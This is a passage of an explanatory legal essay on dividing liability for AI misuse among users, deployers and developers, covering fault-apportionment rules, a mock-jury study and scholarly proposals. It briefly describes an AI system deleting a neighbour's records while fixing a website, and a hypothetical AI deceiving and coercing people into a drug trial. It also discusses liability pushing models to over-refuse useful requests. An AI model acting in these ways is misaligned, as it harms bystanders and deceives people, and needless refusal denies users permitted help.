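| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | National law applies |
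| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Providers of high-risk systems must guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse; other laws govern compensation |

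## How is the loss divided when several parties are liable?

Under the EU directive, a developer whose defective product contributed to an injury owes the victim full compensation, even if a criminal also contributed to it. In most American states, the jury instead assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. How much the victim collects then depends partly on whether the other parties must cover the share of a party who has no money, which in AI cases is often the user.

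Suppose a careless user of an AI system injures someone, who loses $1,000,000. A jury assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 60% to the user, 10% to the deployer and 20% to the developer. The user has no money and no insurance. The injury is indivisible, meaning nobody can say which part of it each party caused.

The law gives jurors little help in choosing these numbers. Writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Department of Transportation v. Thrasher*, Boyle (1994) explained that the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law that states could adopt, requires jurors to consider both the nature of each party's conduct and how far it caused the loss. These factors can conflict, as when a user behaved much worse than the developer but the model's answer did most of the damage. The Act has no formula for combining them, so two sensible juries could give the same developer very different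 shares.

### What the victim's own fault costs

In American law, contributory negligence is the old rule that a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing. In English law, the term means only that the victim's compensation is reduced. Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws* reports that only a few states keep the old rule, among them Alabama, Maryland and North Carolina. In those states, the victim in the example, who was 10% at fault, would recover none of the $1,000,000.

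Nearly all the other states use comparative fault. About a dozen, including California and New York, use the pure version, which reduces the award by the victim's percentage of fault, however large. More than 30 states also reduce the award but bar any compensation once the victim's share reaches 50% or, in some states, 51%. Best and Donohue (2012) point out that one more percentage point of fault can therefore reduce a victim's award from half of the damages to nothing.

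These limits matter most when the user is also the victim, because a bystander whom a user attacks will normally have no share of the fault. OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. If a California jury partly accepted that argument and assigned him 60% of the fault, his parents could still recover 40% of the damages. In Florida, which adopted a 51% bar in 2023, the same finding would generally leave them with nothing.

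Some states compare the victim's negligence with each defendant's separately. Idaho's statute lets a victim recover only from a party who was more negligent than the victim. On that wording, the victim in the example could recover nothing from the deployer, because each bears 10% of the fault.

### When the user has no money

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The deployer pays $100,000 and the developer $200,000, so the victim collects $300,000 and has a worthless claim against the user for another $600,000. Arkansas uses this rule, according to White and Williams, a law firm.

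Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one liable party. The developer alone could have to pay $900,000, although the jury assigned it only 20% of the fault. According to Kennedys, another law firm, the justification is that leaving an innocent person uncompensated is worse than burdening a slightly responsible defendant who can pay. Every state once had this rule, and most have since modified it, but the American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026) shows that Alabama still applies it. A developer that was 1% at fault could therefore have to pay an innocent Alabama victim the whole award, though the victim could recover nothing if they were also 1% at fault.

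A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually ask the others to reimburse it, which lawyers call contribution. The developer's claim against a penniless user is worthless, so it will want the deployer to bear part of the user's share. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court divided an insolvent defendant's share between the two remaining defendants in proportion to their fault. Under that approach, the developer in the example would end up bearing $600,000 and the deployer $300,000.

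The Uniform Comparative Fault Act makes a victim who was at fault share that burden. If a party asks within a year of the judgment, the court redistributes the amount that nobody can collect among everyone else at fault, in proportion to their percentages. The victim, deployer and developer have 10%, 10% and 20%, so they take $150,000, $150,000 and $300,000 of the user's $600,000. If L is the loss, v the victim's share and u the share that nobody can collect, the victim receives:

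L × (1 − v / (1 − u)) = $1,000,000 × (1 − 0.10 / 0.40) = $750,000

| Rule | Victim collects | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint liability only for a party with at least 51% of the fault | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | $750,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with proportional contribution | $900,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

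The Act's drafters wanted to avoid placing the whole risk of an insolvent defendant on either the victim or the other defendants. Reallocation is a reasonable compromise when the victim was careless. When the victim was innocent, v is zero and the victim gets full compensation, just as under joint and several liability.

### Why a 51% threshold does not help

Many legislatures have tried a different compromise, under which a defendant is jointly liable only if it had most of the fault. In the example, only the user meets that threshold, and the user cannot pay. The deployer and the developer pay only their own shares, so the victim still collects $300,000. This will be a common result in misuse cases, because a developer that persuades the jury to blame mainly the user also keeps itself below the threshold.

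A lower threshold could make a large difference. Minnesota raised its threshold from 15% to more than 50% in 2003, according to *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, a page from the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits. A developer with 20% of the fault would have been above the earlier threshold. South Dakota limits a defendant with less than half of the fault to twice its own share, so the victim in the example could collect up to $600,000 from the developer.

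The threshold may also matter less when the user was an employee. An employer that is vicariously liable takes on the employee's whole share. In *Spencer v Johnson* (2021), which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a Pennsylvania jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold. If the user in the example worked for the deployer, the deployer would have 70% of the fault and could owe the full $900,000 in a state with a 51% threshold.

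California divides the loss by type instead. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as pain. Suppose $400,000 of the victim's loss is economic and $600,000 is not. The victim can collect $360,000 of the economic loss from the developer alone. For the non-economic loss, the developer owes $120,000 and the deployer $60,000, so the victim can collect $540,000 in all. The distinction matters in the suits against OpenAI over teenagers' deaths, because much of what a bereaved parent loses is not economic.

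English law keeps joint and several liability for an indivisible injury and lets the defendants claim contribution from each other. Businesses liable for the same damage can also be jointly and severally liable under the EU directive.

### Settlements and missing users

A victim who settles with one defendant may reduce the claim against the others by more than the settlement was worth. Suppose the deployer pays the victim $40,000 before trial. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, the victim's claim falls by the deployer's full $100,000 share, so the victim loses $60,000 by settling. Under the Michigan statute that Boyle contrasted with the Act, the claim would fall by only $40,000, and the other defendants would bear the difference.

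An anonymous user creates a harder problem, because states disagree about whose fault the jury should consider. Under the Act, the jury considers only the fault of the parties to the lawsuit and people who have settled. If nobody can find the user, the jury divides the fault among the victim, the deployer and the developer. If their fault stays in the same proportion, their shares become 25%, 25% and 50%, and the victim's award is $750,000, the same as under reallocation.

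Indiana jurors must consider everyone who contributed to the injury, including people the victim could not have sued. A developer there can blame an unidentified user and reduce its payment accordingly. The absent user has no lawyer in court, so the victim must argue that the user was less to blame.

### When the user meant to do harm

Several liability can be especially hard on the victim of a deliberate attack, because a jury will probably assign most of the fault to the attacker and only a small share to a company that should have prevented the attack. Section 14 of the American Law Institute's 2000 Restatement on apportionment addresses this problem. Under it, a person who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own.

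If the user in the example had acted deliberately and section 14 applied to the developer, the developer would be liable for 80% of the loss, or $800,000. The victim could collect that plus the deployer's $100,000, for a total of $900,000, even in a state that otherwise had only several liability.

The best argument against this rule comes from the Colorado Supreme Court's *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000). After a car accident, Farmers sent its customer Julie Slack to a chiropractor for a second opinion, and he assaulted her. Another customer had already accused him of sexual assault during an examination. The jury valued Slack's injuries at $40,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to the chiropractor, who had settled, and 40% to Farmers. Farmers therefore owed her $16,000 in compensation, plus $16,000 in punitive damages.

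The court upheld the reduction because Colorado's statute on several liability refers to "negligence or fault", which the court read as including deliberate wrongs. It also reasoned that Farmers would have paid only its own share if the chiropractor had hurt Slack by accident, and thought it would be strange for Farmers to pay more because he had done it on purpose. Three justices dissented.

Protecting people from a deliberate wrong may be exactly what the defendant was supposed to do. Without section 14, a more vicious attacker is likely to get a larger share of the fault, so the company pays less because the danger it ignored was so serious. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Rucker, 2013), the Indiana Supreme Court cites decisions from Kansas, Florida and Tennessee that refuse to let a careless defendant benefit in this way. That argument is persuasive when the danger was obvious, but much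 weaker when a defendant who made a minor mistake has to pay for somebody else's atrocity.

The division depends heavily on the wording of a state's statute, as Indiana shows. In *Santelli*, a customer's estate sued the owner of business premises for failing to protect the customer from a third person's crime. An Indiana appeals court adopted section 14 in 2012 (Case Clips, 2012), but the Indiana Supreme Court rejected it the next year because the legislature had included intentional acts in its definition of fault, replaced joint liability with several liability, and did not allow defendants to claim contribution. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota also use several liability in such cases. Rucker added, however, that an Indiana jury may assign more fault to a careless owner than to the criminal, since the crime might have been impossible without the owner's carelessness.

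The Florida precedent could help the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. If she can prove that OpenAI was negligent and that the shooting was a foreseeable result, OpenAI could not reduce what it owed by arguing that the gunman was more to blame. Tesla did benefit from the jury's 67–33 split in *Benavides*, because the driver had been careless but had not meant to hurt anyone.

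Like the risk test, section 14 would require the court to decide exactly what the developer did wrong. In the poisoning case, section 14 would apply only if the developer should have guarded against users who lied about being nurses. The developer could also argue that section 14 doesn't apply because supplying a harmful answer is different from failing to protect someone. It would be odd for the developer to avoid section 14 on that ground, since helping an attacker is hardly better than failing to stop one.

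### Where jurors put the AI system's share

Jurors who blame the AI system have to move its share to somebody else. In the November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, each of the 199 mock jurors judged two of four written cases, all involving a loss of $100,000 that the victim, user and deployer had not intended:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software and shared the recordings. An unknown scammer played one to her husband, who sent the money without calling her.
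- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition received an AI diet plan from a friend, who also suggested fasting. He ignored the plan's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting put him in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The company trained the system on it, strangers obtained long excerpts, and the author lost a book contract.
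- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted business records belonging to a neighbour who shared the server.

Participants divided the fault first with the AI system included and then without it. In a third phase, they learned some rules for calculating what each party owes based on its share of the fault, then divided the fault again with a calculator showing those amounts.

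Thirty-six percent of participants blamed the system in at least one of their two cases. Participants blamed it in about two in five answers about the leaked manuscript and the lost data, but in only 16% of answers about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. This makes sense, because the researchers wrote the cases so that the company's system contributed to the loss only in the first two.

Three participants gave identical first answers about the manuscript and then redistributed the AI system's 15% in different ways:

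| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues measured the movement of blame in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take the system's entire share, as the first participant decided. Any extra blame given to the victim or user counts as "leakage", so both of the other participants' answers showed leakage. By this measure, 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the system showed leakage. The extra blame went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17.

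Under the proportional measure, the other three parties should divide the system's share in proportion to the fault they already had. That would give the victim 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%. The second participant's answer matches these figures after rounding, so only the third participant's answer counts as leakage. By this measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The researchers left out two answers that gave the system all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

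The 27% figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame onto victims and users, because the 73% figure depends on the contested view that the deployer should answer for everything its system does. But proportional scaling also costs the victim money. If liability were several and the user had no money, the author would collect $55,000 under the first participant's division, $47,000 under the second's and $30,000 under the third's.

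In the last phase, the researchers checked whether participants changed their findings to get the victim more money. Some participants learned only comparative fault and several liability. The others learned one rule with a cutoff: contributory negligence, joint and several liability, a 50% bar on the victim's claim or a 51% threshold for joint liability. Their answers crossed a cutoff in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned no such rule. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself. Together, they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the cutoff by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6.

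The few people who crossed a threshold did not mention the money in their explanations. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, but gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the facts.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI should be jointly and severally liable for unintentional, indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon already have similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The proposal would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim. The researchers accept that the proposal could be expensive for smaller AI companies.

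They also infer that jurors would seldom invent fault to make a rich company pay, but the experiment only modestly supports this. Participants saw their earlier answers as they worked, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds, whereas a real juror reaches a verdict once. The participants were also online volunteers with university degrees.

The experiment also did not test intentional wrongs. Even in the kidnapping case, participants could not assign fault to the scammer. The results therefore do not show how a jury would divide responsibility between a chatbot's developer and a murderer.

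### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

In all four cases, one company had both developed and deployed the system. Colorado has enacted a rule for dividing fault when the developer and deployer are different companies. It covers only lawsuits under the state's discrimination laws over decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, if an automated system materially influenced the decision. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

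The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to allocate relative fault between developers and deployers. It creates no new joint and several liability and no new right to sue. If a rejected job applicant won $100,000 and the court put 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the employer, the developer would ordinarily owe $30,000 and the employer $70,000. An applicant with a claim like Derek Mobley's might therefore need to sue both to recover the full amount.

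The law protects developers more than ordinary product liability does. A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. An employer therefore bears the liability for its own misuse, even if the developer should have foreseen it. The law also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use.

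In return, developers and deployers have less freedom to shift these losses by contract. A clause that makes one company cover damages for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions is generally void. In the example, the developer could not use its standard terms to make the employer reimburse its $30,000 unless the employer had used the system in a way the developer never intended or provided for, and the developer had given the employer the documentation the law requires. Either company may still buy insurance.

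## Which rule should the law adopt for misuse?

Scholars disagree about whether a rule like Colorado's, which leaves an employer liable for its own misuse of a hiring system, should apply more widely. Some would also make the developer pay if it was careless, and others would make it pay however careful it was. Other proposals would put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, or protect developers by statute if they meet a safety standard.

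### Should the wrongdoer alone pay?

A person who uses a chatbot to commit fraud chooses the crime, chooses the victims and keeps the money. If the developer has to compensate the victims, it will probably pass the cost on to its other customers, who did nothing wrong. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, by the blogger johnswentworth (2023), quotes a critic who called manufacturers' liability for misuse "an absurd overreach which ignores people's agency". According to Ramakrishnan, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that only particular applications of a technology, not the underlying model, should give rise to liability. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) places misuse within the existing law on intentional torts and negligence, but under that approach victims could still sue a developer that was itself negligent.

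The main objection is that many wrongdoers cannot pay, which leaves victims uncompensated and weakens everybody's incentive to prevent the harm. A user with $20,000 cannot lose more than that in a lawsuit, whether the fraud costs its victims $20,000 or $2 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will identify and sue the user, the user's expected loss is only $2,000. A developer that never has to pay has no legal reason to spend even a small amount on a safeguard. Customers injured by its system can put some pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. Strangers cannot, as the law professor Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability*.

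Defenders of the rule can reply that prison deters people who have no money. That is true only if the police can find them, and a user may be anonymous or in another country. Threatening the user with prison also gives the developer no reason to add a safeguard. Prison is also the wrong response to most carelessness. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that consumers are systematically undeterrable, partly because of cognitive biases. If so, suing careless users transfers money without making them more careful.

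Nobody appears to have counted how many people who misuse AI could pay a judgment. The objection is still strong for anonymous fraud and misuse by teenagers, but it is much weaker when the user is a hospital or a bank.

### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan would make developers pay only when they were careless about foreseeable misuse. His main objection to liability without fault is that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates, so having to pay for all of the harm would give it a reason to block uses that do more good than harm. In one of his examples, a model makes it much more efficient to send emails, and a criminal uses it to send malware to more computers. In another, a lawyer truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases about suicide with it, and later uses what he learned to kill himself.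 Liability without fault would make the developer pay in both cases, which Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a filter costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected harm. It would also block legitimate uses worth $5 million, of which the developer receives $1 million.

If the developer is liable without fault, it adopts the filter, because the filter and the lost revenue cost it $2 million, less than the $3 million it would otherwise expect to pay victims. But society gives up $6 million to avoid $3 million of harm, so it is $3 million worse off. Under negligence, an accurate court would count the whole $6 million as the burden of the precaution in Learned Hand's formula and find that a careful developer could leave the filter out.

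The result reverses if the filter is narrower. Suppose it costs the same and prevents the same harm, but blocks legitimate uses worth only $1 million, of which the developer receives $200,000. The filter now costs the developer $1.2 million and society $2 million, leaving society $1 million better off. A developer that is liable without fault will adopt it. A developer that is liable for negligence will adopt it only if it expects a court to recognise that a careful company would have done so. If victims cannot prove that, the developer saves $1.2 million by leaving the filter out, and liability without fault is the better rule.

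| Rule | Broad filter, which costs society more than it saves | Narrow filter, which saves society more than it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrongdoer pays | Developer leaves it out | Developer leaves it out |
| Negligence, with an accurate court | Developer leaves it out | Developer adopts it |
| Negligence, with a court that overlooks the filter | Developer leaves it out | Developer leaves it out |
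| Liability without fault | Developer adopts it | Developer adopts it |

More generally, let c be the cost of the filter, h the harm it prevents, v the value of the legitimate uses it blocks and s the share of that value the developer receives. A developer that is liable without fault adopts the filter if c + sv < h, but the filter benefits society only if c + v < h. With the figures above, the developer adopts the filter if the blocked uses are worth less than $10 million, but society benefits only if they are worth less than $2 million. The two tests are the same if the developer receives the full value of its model, or if the filter blocks hardly anything useful.

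Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should reward the uncaptured benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. But a general grant of $4 million would not change the decision about the broad filter, because the developer would still compare $2 million with $3 million. The government would have to pay the $4 million specifically for the uses that the filter blocks. Ramakrishnan doubts any legislature could design such a precise subsidy, and he is probably right, since officials would need to know the value of each kind of answer a model might give.

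The best evidence that liability can suppress valuable products comes from vaccines. Ramakrishnan cites work by Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded vaccine makers from liability, research flourished, regulators approved several new vaccines and prices partly stabilised. The comparison is imperfect because Congress also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Nobody appears to have measured how much the threat of liability makes AI models refuse useful requests. At least one developer recognises the pressure, since Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models contrasts frank information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

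### Should a careful developer pay too?

Weil's best argument for liability without fault is that it encourages developers to invent new precautions. A developer that must pay for all the harm has a reason to look for any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, it can usually stop looking once it has adopted the established safeguards.

Courts also tend to define carelessness narrowly. Weil explains that when someone driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Similarly, he expects courts to examine an AI company's safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

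Ramakrishnan answers that negligence can cover the decision to release a product. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball hit a woman, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

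These cases show that negligence law is broader than Weil suggests, but they would help few victims of misuse. A general-purpose model has millions of lawful users, so it would be hard to prove that no careful company would have released it. The cases also do not answer his point about invention, since a company is rarely negligent for failing to use a technique that does not exist.

Another objection, made by Geistfeld (2026) in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that strict liability could leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the much higher cost of insuring them against injury. This concern is serious when customers bear that cost through the price of the service, but less so when a user attacks a stranger who never bought anything from the developer.

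American judges would also have difficulty adopting the rule themselves. They impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but generally on the person who carries out the activity, not on the seller of the equipment. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not in its misuse. The American Law Institute's third Restatement also excludes activities in common usage, so the argument for calling a powerful model abnormally dangerous will weaken as more companies release similar ones.

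A legislature could overcome these obstacles, but it would have to decide which abilities count. Ramakrishnan gives the example of finding weaknesses in computer code, a skill that can help attackers break into a system and defenders repair it.

Some supporters of strict liability would apply it only to certain misuses. Logue would limit his version to physical harm. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design does not apply when the user intended the system's wrongful conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants strict liability to cover deliberate misuse, but only in disasters.

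### When the disaster is bigger than the company

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers of the most powerful AI models liable without fault. This liability would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers and users would be exempt from it, but victims could still sue them under existing law. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years afterwards.

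The filter example gives this approach some support. Help with making a biological weapon has few legitimate uses, so even a developer that blocks too much of it does limited damage. Blocking too much would do more damage with some of the other dangerous abilities the proposal would cover, particularly those that help both attackers and defenders of computer systems.

The proposal's main weakness is that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion of assets, which could cause a $200 billion disaster, chooses among three safety programmes. The developer can lose only its $5 billion, while the public bears the full loss. The expected costs below follow from his figures.

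| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Company's total expected cost if liable without fault | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

A company that considered only these costs would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives, because the company can escape liability by being careful. This works if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the company would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better for it than a cost of $60 million. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. So on his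 own figures, negligence improves the incentive but does not fully correct it.

Weil would instead charge developers for disasters that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into a drug trial, harming each by $100,000. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. A comparable misuse case might involve an attacker who used a model to make a pathogen but infected only a few people.

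The extra damages in the drug trial would be 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve such high multiples, and that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. His method also depends on how often a small accident happens before a large one. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused a small accident first, developers would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion risk. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, an objection discussed under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

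His other proposal, compulsory insurance, is more practical. Before releasing a dangerous model, the developer would have to satisfy an insurer or persuade investors to put up enough money to cover the risk. An insurer would have a financial reason to check the safeguards. But if no insurer would cover the worst disasters, the legislature would have to choose between banning the model and accepting that part of the loss would go uncompensated.

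### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The NYU law professor Catherine Sharkey argues that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She traces this principle to the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi. Its great advantage is that it does not settle in advance whether the developer or the user should pay. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that product liability, combined with regulation, can meet many of the challenges AI presents.

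If a public chatbot tells someone who falsely claims to be a nurse what dose of a drug is toxic, the developer can probably prevent the harm more easily than anyone except the person who lied. If a hospital supplies the same chatbot to its staff, the hospital knows who its nurses are and can check a login. A developer that publishes its model's weights has to take its precautions before release.

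An upstream company may be the cheapest avoider even if someone else made the product that caused the injury. In *T.H. v Novartis* (2017), children sued the maker of a brand-name asthma drug, although their mother had taken a generic version. Makers of generics must copy the brand-name label, so a better warning from Novartis would have appeared on both. The California Supreme Court allowed the claim (Sharkey 2024, *Tort Theory and the Restatements*). A developer could be in a similar position if its deployers have no practical way to change a dangerous feature of its model.

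One objection is that judges disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. In *Air & Liquid Systems v DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a company that made equipment such as turbines should have warned users about asbestos in the equipment's parts, which another company made. According to Sharkey, both the majority and the dissent looked for the company better placed to warn people. Six justices chose the equipment maker, and three chose the parts maker.

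Sharkey accepts that her approach does not necessarily show who should win. She has found that judges often guess at the facts because the lawyers have not supplied them, so she proposes that the parties submit evidence. That would help, but there is little of the necessary evidence on AI. Lawsuits have revealed how often OpenAI's systems flagged or refused particular users, but nobody appears to have compared what it would cost a developer, a deployer and a potential victim to prevent the same misuse. When a user requests ordinary-looking code for a harmful purpose, the user may be the only one who knows that purpose.

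The principle may therefore be more useful to a legislature writing rules for a class of cases than to a jury deciding a single case. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a single rule for all AI. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme designed by the legislature, depending on the setting and the harm. Different rules would fit the facts better, but a company whose model has many uses might have to argue about which rule applies before anyone considered what the company did wrong.

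### Should a safety standard replace the jury?

Jurors judge a safeguard after it has failed and somebody has been injured, so they may underestimate how reasonable it looked beforehand. A statute that protected developers who met a fixed standard would let experts decide in advance which safeguards are reasonable. Developers would know what they had to do, and insurers would know what they were covering.

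*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* uses the weedkiller Roundup to show why courts may be bad at technical questions. Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, was soaked in it when a hose broke, and doctors diagnosed him with cancer a few months later. He won his lawsuit against the manufacturer, Monsanto, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considers the herbicide unlikely to cause cancer. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, so the case is not a clear example of jurors ignoring science. The dispute was also largely about causation, which a court would still have to decide under strict liability.

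Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge AI safeguards without understanding a model's inner workings. In car design cases, courts examine the manufacturer's policies and decisions and the vehicle's fatality rate. Weil considers strict liability easier to apply because a court does not have to define reasonable care. It is easier for an ordinary claim, but estimating the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster that never happened would be much harder than deciding whether a company should have installed a filter. No study appears to have tested how accurately judges or juries assess AI safeguards.

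The main objection to statutory protection is that nobody knows what the standard should contain. Weil makes this argument against copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to carry insurance up to that limit. He writes that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but that no regulator can write rules that would make an AI system of any ability safe.

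A standard could still cover familiar kinds of misuse, and a legislature could withdraw the protection when new dangers appear. The law on medical devices provides a model. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that federal law shields a manufacturer from state-law liability if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully reviewed its device's safety and effectiveness, but not if the FDA cleared the device only because it was substantially equivalent to an existing one. Sharkey would also let injured people sue if they had evidence of a risk that the FDA had not considered.

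Under her approach, a developer would stay protected from claims about a method of bypassing safeguards if the regulator had already considered that method, but not if the method was new. This would be much better for the public than the stalled Illinois bill, under which a developer could earn protection by publishing its own safety documents. But it would require a regulator able to test the models. Without one, the standard would amount to whatever the companies already do.

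### How much did the model add?

A developer should not be liable for harm that the user would have caused anyway. The but-for test already excludes such harm, but it works badly when a model increases the scale of an existing crime.

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to steal $1,000 from each of 100 people, and would have defrauded 60 of them without it. The model added 40 victims and $40,000 of harm, but nobody can tell which 40. Each victim can show only a 40% chance of having been safe without the model, which falls short of the usual more-likely-than-not standard, so the developer pays nothing. If the fraudster could have defrauded only 40 people without the model, each victim's chance rises to 60%. The developer might then have to pay all 100 victims a total of $100,000, although the model added only $60,000 of harm.

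A court could correct both results by making the developer pay each victim in proportion to that chance. American courts have occasionally departed from the ordinary test in a similar way. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the drug that injured her, and the California Supreme Court let her recover damages from manufacturers according to their market shares.

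A negligence claim is harder to prove than a strict liability claim because the victim must compare what happened with what a careful developer's model would have done. Weil counts this in favour of strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules on proof when the defendant was clearly at fault. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi held that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused the accident.

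That inference is reasonable when an impulsive user gets an immediate answer and acts on it, but weaker when a determined attacker could have used another company's model. Still, if every careless developer could escape liability by pointing to the others, none of them would have a financial reason to improve. Tests of a model's abilities do not measure what a particular person could have done without it, so they cannot settle whether the inference holds in a given case. Scholars on both sides mostly argue from examples.

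### Would liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour creates documents that may help a victim's lawyer prove that the model caused the injury. They may also help prove that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore worries that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate. This is especially troubling because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

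He argues that strict liability could make the problem worse. When a company runs a model on its own computers, its logs may show that an attacker used the model to break into a hospital's network. If the company publishes the weights and the attacker downloads them, the hospital may never be able to prove which model was involved. Any liability rule therefore gives the company some reason to publish the weights, even when that is more dangerous. Negligence also gives it a reason not to publish, because a court could find the publication careless, but strict liability does not.

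Some rules could even penalise a company for adding safeguards, which Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls a "perfection tax". If a court treated every failure of a safeguard as a malfunction because the developer meant it to work, a company with many safeguards could be worse off than one with none. He would instead compare the system's performance with what consumers expected after an adequate warning. This test is sensible for customers, but a bystander who never saw the warning could not have formed those expectations.

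Lawsuits can also reveal risks. Sharkey (2024) argues that product liability should continue to produce information about medical AI while the FDA develops better ways to monitor it. There is some evidence for this from cars, where a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, cited by Ramakrishnan, found that private lawyers had directly helped to start recalls by investigating defects. Families suing OpenAI have alleged that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If they can prove it, the public will have learned something important from the litigation.

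Both effects could occur together. Lawyers may uncover what a company already knows, and the prospect of this may make the company less willing to find out more. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger among AI developers. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check whether developers are investigating the risks properly. A court could also treat a developer's failure to run an obvious test as careless, but the victim would still have to show what the test would have found.
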